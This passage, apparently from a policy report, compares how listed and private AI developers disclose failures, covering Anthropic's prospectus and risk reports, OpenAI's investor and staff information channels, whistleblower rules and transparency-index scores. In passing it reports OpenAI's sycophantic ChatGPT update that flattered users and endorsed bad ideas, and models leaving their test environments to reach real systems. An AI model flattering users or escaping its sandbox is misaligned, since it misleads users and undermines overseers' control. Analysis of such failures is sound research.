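At that pace, a year of work would fall about 11 days short of two years' progress at the old rate. "Less than a factor of 2" could equally have meant 1.2. The phrase resembles a half-truth, although a few words in a voluntary report may not have been material to anyone's investment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

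Anthropic disclosed more promptly in its filings than in its safety reports. If it made its decision after 2 November, when it wrote that it "may imminently" meet the threshold, it told investors within eight days. Section 11 is a likely reason for the speed. In the first amendment, Anthropic had written, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." If it had left that sentence in place without mentioning its new decision, buyers could have argued that the prospectus was misleading when it took effect. The lawyers therefore had a reason to keep the passage current until the shares went on sale, while the August report had no similar deadline.

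The filings were much less specific. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment gave quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the acceleration, even after deciding that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not describe them because Anthropic had redacted them as information that could help its competitors.

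Anthropic also had less reason to hide this than an ordinary failure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as describing a business plan that depends on AI improving AI. If that is right, investors are paying for the same event that triggers a safety warning. The same lawyers might be slower to add a failure that made the product look worse.

### Extreme warnings or understatement

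Nolan called the warnings "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) led with the phrase "existential risk to humanity". The real text is not much milder than a joke version that journalists drafted before the filing for Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, which offered no guarantee that the company's products would not bring about "the collapse of civilization".

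Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. In his view, it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

The two reactions differ mainly in what they compare the prospectus with. Next to other prospectuses, it is extreme. Next to what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, it is restrained. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Applying the lower figure to the company's $1.5 trillion value at listing gives an expected loss to shareholders of

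0.10 × $1.5 trillion = $150 billion,

nearly twice what Anthropic raised. On Amodei's own numbers, then, the risk would be far more material than anything else in the document, and "could" is a weak way to describe it.

A serious counterargument is that the risk of human extinction, however grave, gives a reasonable investor little reason to prefer one share to another. Extinction would make every alternative to Anthropic's shares worthless too, and Amodei's estimate covers AI in general, including systems that other companies build. Before the filing, The State of AI similarly argued that securities law is based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial, and that lawyers could call extinction either the most material risk ever filed or "a category error". It also warned that disclosing too little would be risky, because Anthropic's own alignment staff had publicly said more.

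Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but objects that it treats them only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on harm to everyone else. He has more grounds for asking this of Anthropic than of most companies because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects.

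He is right that harm to strangers need not count as material, but his examples are weaker than his argument. They include a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and a Kenyan worker who labeled disturbing text. Neither case involved Anthropic, and a prospectus could hardly list every harm AI has done.

Anthropic's voluntary reports fill only part of this gap. The risk reports deal with catastrophes, so they would not cover a doctor who slowly loses a skill. Chakravorti criticizes the company's annual account of its public mission for describing effort and not results. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, does give results in her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but they are all successes, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found using Claude.

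### Whether legal liability makes a prospectus more reliable

Investors have good reasons to trust a prospectus more than a safety report. SEC staff review drafts of a prospectus, and Section 11 imposes liability for even honest mistakes in it. A safety report is subject only to the antifraud rule, which does not punish honest mistakes.

The February risk report contained such a mistake. Among its protections against biological misuse, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions", meaning people who could use its models without the filters. Tens of thousands of contractors were then using Claude without the filters, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". If the vetting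 claim had appeared in a registration statement and had been material, buyers could have sued without proving that anyone at Anthropic knew it was misleading.

METR found a different weakness in the same report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

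SEC review provides limited assurance that a prospectus is accurate. By law, the cover must state that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the first amendment to its S-1, includes this notice. SEC staff can ask a company to explain an unclear sentence about acceleration, but unlike METR, they do not recalculate the acceleration from internal data.

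METR is better qualified as a reviewer but less independent. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed an earlier review altogether. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier review, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but did not do so for the August one.

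The prospectus is also reliable partly because it is vague. Anthropic will never have to correct the statement that biological misuse "could result in even greater harm". It had to correct "very low" because that was a definite judgment that new evidence could contradict. Readers who want to know how Claude has failed will learn more from a specific report that sometimes needs correcting than from a warning that cannot be wrong.

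According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Publishing specifics therefore carries legal risk, and a listed company has more shareholders who could cite such statements in a lawsuit.

### Voluntary reporting during registration

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). Companies often say less between submitting a draft and listing, because the 1933 Act restricts publicity that might help sell the shares. They can generally keep publishing the kind of factual business information they published before.

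Anthropic already had a habit of reporting uncomfortable findings, and it continued to do so. In February it disclosed that two of its models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Between 30 July and 23 October it published at least six accounts of failures or misuse, including those of the contractor chats and the false murder tip.

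Anthropic's reports on deliberate misuse did become less frequent. The September report came ten months after the previous one, while the 2025 reports were three to five months apart. But most of that gap came before the June registration, so the registration probably did not cause it.

The number of reports does not prove that Anthropic was more open, because it also had more to report. Some disclosures followed events outside the company. The UK institute published its findings first, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered that its models had reached real systems only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look. He doubts that Anthropic would notice the next such failure unprompted.

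The approaching sale may even have encouraged disclosure. Buyers cannot easily claim that a company hid a failure if it published the details before they bought, so a company facing strict liability has a reason to release bad news early. Anthropic disclosed the murder tip 17 days before it made its prospectus public. The timing fits this explanation, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic finding the tip on 28 September and needing 11 days to investigate. On its own schedule of three to six months, Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. It would be the first since the listing, with no approaching share sale to encourage disclosure.

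## OpenAI: what a private company tells investors, staff and the public

OpenAI was the only one of the six developers still private on 5 December 2026. It had published no prospectus to compare with its safety reports, so outsiders had to learn about its failures from its own voluntary accounts, other companies' filings, lawsuits and leaks. Its investors and staff may learn more through private contracts and a few SEC rules, but usually on condition that they keep it confidential.

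### Why OpenAI put off its listing

OpenAI announced its draft filing of June 2026 because it expected the news to leak. The company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that a listing might be some way off because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. Two months earlier, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said that when a company lists, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". She meant this as an attraction, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), and said OpenAI was already measuring its revenue the way a listed company would.

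In September Altman gave a different reason, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety", as Garfinkle reported. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI, and his post had set off calls to slow its development. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, quotes Altman as saying OpenAI had a lot to do, including on what safety would require and how the industry and governments could work together.

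Altman did not explain why that work would be easier without public shareholders. One possibility is that a listed company that held back a product for safety reasons would see its share price fall and have to defend the decision every quarter. Another is that OpenAI would have had to describe its safety problems in a registration statement, with strict liability for mistakes, while those problems were changing from week to week. Anthropic faced the same difficulty but listed ten weeks after he spoke.

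Money may also have mattered. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, relayed reports from June, well before the safety alarm, that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. But waiting has a cost, because $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed in early 2026 to invest depends on OpenAI either listing or reaching a technical milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

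### What a standard investor agreement provides

Investors in a private company get information mainly through contract terms called information rights. OpenAI's contracts are not public, and investors who put in billions can negotiate their own terms. In the United States, the usual starting point is the *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group. It shows what information an investor can normally expect.

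Only a "Major Investor" qualifies, meaning one that holds at least the number of shares set in the contract. The law firm MoFo explains that this spares the company from reporting in detail to more than a handful of investors.

A Major Investor receives annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year and quarterly accounts within 45 days of the end of the quarter. Monthly accounts within 30 days are optional. It also receives a count of all shares and options, and the annual budget once the board has approved it, which listed companies do not have to publish. The largest listed companies have 60 days to file their annual report (10-K) and 40 days to file each quarterly report (10-Q), so a Major Investor sees quarterly figures almost as soon as the public sees Alphabet's. The information it receives is all financial and does not cover how the product behaves.

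The inspection clause is broader. A Major Investor may visit the company, examine its books and question its officers during business hours. The company does not have to create new documents for the visit, and it may withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential, which would easily include a safety failure that nobody outside the company knows about.

Some investors also negotiate the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, who receives the directors' papers. This is probably the most useful contractual right for learning about AI failures, because the board may hear of a serious incident long before it affects the accounts. Microsoft had such an observer at OpenAI for some months before giving up the seat in July 2024. The company can still exclude an observer from some discussions, for instance those that would reveal trade secrets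 or put it at a competitive disadvantage.

The model contract lets the company exclude competitors from these rights. An investment firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of a rival and cannot appoint any of the rival's directors, so a fund can hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and still receive reports. Amazon, which develops its own AI models, might receive nothing unless its contract made an exception. The investors best able to understand a technical failure may therefore have the weakest claim to be told about it. OpenAI has applied a version of this rule, according to Altman, who said under oath in his litigation with Musk that the company had told investors with access to confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

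Investors must keep what they learn confidential and may use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. They can share it with their lawyers, accountants and partners, and with a prospective buyer of their shares who accepts the same duty. They can also disclose what the law requires, after notifying the company.

These rights end just before the company lists. According to NVCA's notes, a listed company can tell investors only what it files with the SEC. The largest investors may therefore know less about a company after it lists than before, while everyone else knows more.

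In the earlier example, a developer's coding agent deleted customers' databases on 15 August. If the contract included monthly accounts, a Major Investor would have August's figures by 30 September and the quarter's figures by 14 November. These might show refunds or lost sales, but not what caused them. An investor who noticed the losses could ask an officer about them, but the officer could decline to discuss the safeguard that failed.

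### The right to inspect under Delaware law

Smaller shareholders can fall back on state law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect company records for a "proper purpose", which means one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders, such as investigating possible misconduct.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records on 25 March 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Books and Records Inspection Under the Amended §220* (2025), stockholders had increasingly obtained emails and other informal records, and companies complained that inspection had become like the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The statute now limits "books and records" to a list of formal documents. The most useful documents for investigating an AI failure are the minutes of the board and its committees and the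 materials that directors received for their decisions. The list also includes three years of annual accounts, but not emails between directors or material shared only among officers and employees.

A court can order a company to produce more in two situations. If the company never kept certain formal records, such as minutes, the court can order the nearest equivalent. Otherwise the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are "necessary and essential". Before 2025 the stockholder only had to show that the records were more likely than not essential.

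Legal and policy staff sent senior executives a memo about the Google+ flaw that warned of regulators' interest. Stockholders today probably could not obtain a similar memo unless someone had also given it to the board. They must also describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", which is hard to do for a failure they have not heard of. If they succeed, the company can require confidentiality and redact anything unrelated to their purpose.

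Many investors in private companies do not have the right to inspect company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Under the National Venture Capital Association's model contract, every investor waives that right until the company lists on a stock exchange. Investors too small to qualify as Major Investors get only a statement of how many shares and options exist, on request and at most once a quarter.

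### The risks OpenAI described to investors

In March 2026 CNBC saw a financial document, now partly public, that OpenAI had given to prospective investors in its latest funding round. It included a long section on risks. No rule requires such a section in a private placement to institutions, but warnings help protect private companies, as well as public ones, from fraud claims.

Most of the risks CNBC described were commercial. OpenAI warned that it depended on Microsoft for much of its financing and computing power, and that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off its supply of chips. It put its computing commitments at roughly $665 billion through 2030. An OpenAI spokesperson called the passage on Microsoft a standard legal risk factor, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*.

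OpenAI covered AI failures in the section on lawsuits, as Meta and SpaceX do in their filings. It disclosed at least 14 suits in California by ChatGPT users or their families, who blamed its products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". OpenAI wrote that it was reviewing the cases in light of its "existing industry-leading safeguards" and the complex causes of mental illness.

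The suits were not new, although the total may have been. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI in August 2025. By November, OpenAI had responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI had also told the public more about its safeguards than CNBC found in the investor document. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote on its blog that the safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. In October 2025 it published results from tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An earlier version of GPT-5 had behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of them, and an updated version in 91%. An investor who read only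 "industry-leading safeguards" would not have known that the earlier version failed in 23% of these conversations, although CNBC quoted only parts of the document and the rest may have been more specific.

OpenAI's investors lack even some basic financial facts. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, holds warrants (rights to acquire more shares). According to the data company PitchBook (2026), the number of shares they cover is undisclosed, so investors cannot calculate how much the warrants would dilute their stakes.

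### What staff receive with their shares

Employees of private AI companies receive much of their pay in shares. Rule 701 exempts these shares from registration because companies issue them to pay people rather than to raise money. If a company issues more than $10 million worth in any 12 months, it must give recipients a summary of the share plan, information about the risks of the investment, and financial statements no more than 180 days old. A company that fails to do so can lose the exemption for all the shares it issued in that period, including the first $10 million worth.

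Most private companies rely on this rule. If OpenAI does too, it must be far above the threshold, because its staff have sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. The package the rule requires is the closest thing employees get to a prospectus. A company that grants shares all year needs new accounts for it at least every six months, about as often as listed companies would report under the SEC's half-yearly proposal.

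The rule has two weaknesses as a source of information about AI failures. It does not specify which risks the company must describe, so a general warning about AI may be enough. It also requires disclosure only when staff acquire their shares. The company must provide the information before an employee exercises stock options, or before it grants restricted stock units (promises of shares that vest over time). Someone who received units in 2023 therefore has no right under Rule 701 to hear about a failure in 2026.

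Companies have sometimes broken the rule rather than disclose their finances. Before it listed, Google issued more than $80 million of options to staff over two years without registering them or providing the financial information required above the threshold, then $5 million. The SEC found that Google had thought disclosure would put it at a strategic disadvantage. Google settled in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine.

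### Selling shares before a listing

Staff might also expect information when the company or outside investors make a tender offer for their shares. Some federal rules on tender offers apply to private companies too. The offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, and for at least ten more after a change in price. Section 14(e) of the 1934 Act prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with the offer. Unlike bidders for a listed company's shares, bidders for a private company's shares do not have to file a detailed document with the SEC, so the offer can open and close without any public record.

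| Sale | Amount | Valuation of the company | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Less than the $5 billion to $6 billion investors wanted | About $350 billion, by press reports | Outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

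Public information about these sales comes mostly from unnamed sources and concerns the terms. In the 2024 sale, SoftBank offered $210 a share. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers had to have received their stock units more than two years earlier and had until 24 December to decide. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) lists Thrive Capital and Dragoneer among the other buyers in the October 2025 sale. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, so staff kept more than a third of what they could have sold.

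Anthropic's staff also held back from selling shares. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, suggests that some expected a better price after a listing. They were right, since the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) put staff sales at the two companies at $14 billion in June, before OpenAI's latest offer.

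No document that either company gave to sellers in these offers is known to have become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any mentioned an AI failure. Sellers would have had little use for that information, because they mainly need to know about good news that would raise the price. If a company hides bad news, they may be paid more than their shares are worth. In the SEC's best-known case of this kind, it charged Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin-care drugs, in 2011 with buying back shares from employees at far too low a price while hiding offers that valued the company much higher.

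In a share sale, the buyer is the one who needs to know about the company's failures. Earlier buyers SoftBank and Thrive had already invested in OpenAI and could ask questions. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that the buyer in August 2026 was OpenAI itself. Neither side of that sale had a financial reason to demand disclosure of bad news, because OpenAI already knew about its own failures and sellers at a fixed price could only gain from not discussing them.

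Tender offers can also discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from tender offers, which were practically their only way to sell their shares. For years, the people who knew most about the company's failures had reason to think they could lose most of their savings by criticizing it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise.

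### Whether informed insiders can replace public reports

Private channels have advantages. Under a confidentiality agreement, a company can tell a few investors things it would never print in a 10-K, and those investors can ask follow-up questions. Large investors can also press the company to fix a problem, perhaps sooner than a regulator would. If disclosure is meant only to protect investors, private channels may work better than 69,800 words of risk factors.

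It works less well for anyone else, because an investor who learns of a failure has promised to keep quiet and would lose money by speaking. SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI in the round that closed in March 2026. If news of a serious failure reduced the value of OpenAI by 5%, each would lose

0.05 × $30 billion = $1.5 billion

on that investment alone. Staff are in the same position on a smaller scale, especially in the months before a tender offer. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already working toward its next one when it announced the draft prospectus in June.

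An investor who loses confidence can sell the shares to a buyer who accepts the same confidentiality terms. The information then passes to the buyer but still does not reach the customers or other people whom a failure might hurt. It may not reach all the owners either. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a listed fund that in 2026 had about 18% of its assets, or $134 million, in an indirect stake in Anthropic, which was then private. People who bought the fund could see its valuation of the stake but had no information rights in Anthropic.

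Telling investors and staff something in confidence does not count as disclosure under the four tests of candor. It can lead to disclosure if someone leaks the information, which happens fairly often at OpenAI. The investor document and the company's audited accounts reached reporters within months of each other.

### What partners' filings and leaks reveal

A private company's finances can become public through the reports of its listed partners. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has to include the results of that stake in its own accounts. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, it reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Dividing by its share gives a rough estimate of what OpenAI lost in those three months:

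$3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $11.5 billion.

The estimate is crude, because Microsoft's figure is after tax and its share of OpenAI was about 32.5% before OpenAI's later funding rounds. Using that share would put the loss at about $9.5 billion. Even so, the public learned more about OpenAI's losses from this estimate than from OpenAI.

Some of Anthropic's computing bills became public in the same way before it listed. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, although either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. SEC staff then asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract as well. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings.

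How much a partner reveals depends on what is material to the partner. Anthropic's two largest computing deals were with Google and Amazon, and neither supplier's filings gave a separate figure for its deal, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But Amazon did report a gain of $12.3 billion from its Anthropic shares in one quarter. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a deal that supplied Anthropic with chips. Its press release named Anthropic, but its 8-K referred only to "a customer". CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, announced a multi-year contract with Anthropic in a press release but did not mention the company in its SEC filings.

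These filings contain almost nothing about AI failures. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and probably knows more about the models' faults than any other outside company, yet in its 10-K it admits only to unnamed "instances". A failure at OpenAI would rarely be material to a company of Microsoft's size.

Leaks have revealed more about OpenAI's finances than filings have. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), published that June, gave figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. A large listed company would have had to publish its 2025 accounts by about 1 March, about three and a half months before these figures appeared.

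The public also saw OpenAI's accounts only in pieces. Zitron put the 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, gave a figure little more than half that, on revenue of $13 billion. Cape Fear Advisors reports an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, and attributes the difference to changes in the value of financial instruments that OpenAI had issued. These figures probably measure different things, but readers without the full accounts cannot easily reconcile them. The leak also showed how much OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, which matters to Microsoft's shareholders as well. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* puts the amount at $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

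### OpenAI's own accounts of its failures

OpenAI has sometimes explained its AI failures in more detail than any listed developer has in a filing. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas. Users posted examples within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a much longer one on 2 May.

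The second post explained how the failure happened. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which appears to have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It wrote that the release had been the wrong decision.

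OpenAI's account was prompt, specific and unusually complete, since few companies volunteer that their own testers had doubts. It fails only the last test, because users had exposed the problem first. Google's explanation of the Gemini images was similar but said less about what its staff had noticed before the release. OpenAI was private while Google was publicly listed, so a company clearly does not need to be listed to give a good account.

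In 2026 OpenAI also reported that some of its models had left their test environments. Users could not have noticed these failures in a chat window, so disclosing them is a better test of whether the company volunteers bad news. According to Mowshowitz, the failures at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own test records.

OpenAI has been less open about security. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of its technology from an internal discussion forum. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the theft from The New York Times in July 2024. By contrast, when a bug affected ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI explained it within four days and volunteered that it might have exposed some subscribers' payment details. The bug exposed customers' data, whereas OpenAI judged that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. When disclosure is voluntary,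 the company makes such judgments itself, and outsiders usually cannot review them.

### Fraud law and staff who want to speak

The antifraud rule sets a minimum standard of honesty for private companies, and it can cover claims about how well a product works. In the best-known example, a jury convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors with false claims about the company's blood tests. It acquitted her of defrauding patients, who had relied on the same tests for their health. The verdict depended on the evidence for each charge, but it is consistent with a system in which investors have the clearest legal claim to the truth about a private company's product.

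Nate, a private company with a shopping app, is a closer parallel to an AI developer. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete online purchases without human help. Federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him in April 2025, alleging that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

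Journalists reported the problems at both companies before the authorities acted. The Wall Street Journal exposed Theranos in 2015, more than two years before the SEC charged it, and The Information reported on Nate's use of human workers in 2022. Both founders had also made specific claims that others could check. If a private company tells investors nothing about its safeguards, prosecutors have much less evidence on which to build a case.

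The SEC has looked into OpenAI too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the agency had asked for internal records and was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. No charges are known. The SEC does not usually announce when it drops an inquiry, so it could have found nothing or never finished.

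SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any reward for such a report.

In July 2024 The Washington Post published a letter in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of similar violations. They told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure agreements. The SEC is not known to have acted on the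 complaint.

Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so even full compliance with it would help with only some AI failures. The rule does not protect an engineer who believes that a model is dangerous but has no evidence that the company misled an investor, or one who goes to a newspaper.

Whistleblowers have somewhat more protection at listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids these companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor. At private companies, the main federal protection for securities whistleblowers is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which the Supreme Court held in 2018 covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Since Anthropic's listing, an engineer there who tells a manager that the company is misleading investors about a safeguard has been able to bring a federal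 claim if the company retaliates, while an OpenAI engineer would generally have to go to the SEC first.

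## Transparency scores of listed and private developers

The failures described so far are only those that became public, so they may not be typical of listed or private companies. Two outside indexes assess every developer they cover on the same questions, so listed and private companies can be compared directly. The result depends on which companies take part and on whether xAI is counted as listed or private.

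### How the indexes work

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer can earn one point on each of 100 yes-or-no indicators about its flagship model. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its risks; and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from what the companies had published. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company could then respond to its draft score.

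The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies in six domains and could weigh the 37 indicators within them as they saw fit. The institute averages the grades into a score, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey and by endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organized.

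| Developer | Ownership when scored | Transparency index, December 2025 | Safety index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Listed | 95 | Not graded |
| Writer | Private | 72 | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Private | 66 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Private | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | Listed | 41 | 2.01 |
| Amazon | Listed | 39 | Not graded |
| OpenAI | Private | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | Private | 32 | 0.47 |
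| Meta | Listed | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | Listed | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Private | 18 | 0.33 |
| Midjourney | Private | 14 | Not graded |
| xAI | Private | 14 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | Not scored | 0.88 |

The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft has no score on either index. xAI was hard to classify as listed or private for the safety index, because SpaceX listed nine days after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

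### The comparison in numbers

On the transparency index, the five listed companies averaged

(95 + 41 + 39 + 31 + 26) ÷ 5 = 46.4,

with scores from 26 to 95. The eight private companies averaged 37.1, with scores from 14 to 72. Wan and colleagues also found established companies slightly ahead of startups. They describe xAI as publicly traded, which it was not, but their average of 46.4 for the established companies fits only the other five.

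Listed and private developers scored almost the same on the safety index on average. The listed companies averaged 1.27, with scores from 0.87 to 2.01, and the private ones averaged 1.28, with scores from 0.33 to 2.66. The listed group includes Z.ai, which reports to investors in Hong Kong and not to the SEC. Without Z.ai, the listed average would be 1.40.

| Grouping | Transparency: listed | Transparency: private | Safety: listed | Safety: private |
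|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership when scored | 46.4 | 37.1 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Top scorer removed (IBM; Anthropic) | 34.3 | 37.1 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| xAI counted as listed | 41.0 | 40.4 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| xAI and Anthropic counted as listed | 41.7 | 39.5 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| Only Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 36.0 | 31.7 | 1.67 | 1.86 |

Without IBM, the listed companies' 9.3-point lead becomes a 2.9-point lead for the private companies. Counting xAI as listed almost eliminates the gap on the transparency index and puts the private companies clearly ahead on the safety index. Counting Anthropic as listed too puts the listed companies back in the lead, although no company has changed its behavior. Among the five American developers scored on both indexes, the listed ones lead on transparency and the private ones lead on safety.

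The 9.3-point lead could easily be due to chance. Of the 1,287 ways to pick five of the 13 companies, 340 (26%) give the five at least as large a lead over the other eight. The scores are too few and too scattered to detect a modest effect of listing in either direction. They do show that listing is not enough to make a company transparent, since Meta and Alibaba scored below the overall average of 41, and that an unlisted company can score well, as Writer did.

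The transparency index probably also flatters the listed group. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia, all listed, declined to take part and received no score, as did two private companies, Cohere and 01.AI. But the researchers considered six other companies too important to leave out and scored them without their own reports. Five of those six were private, and together the six averaged only 25 points. If the seven that declined had also scored 25 each, the averages would have been

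listed: (232 + 5 × 25) ÷ 10 = 35.7
private: (297 + 2 × 25) ÷ 10 = 34.7.

### The indicators closest to candor

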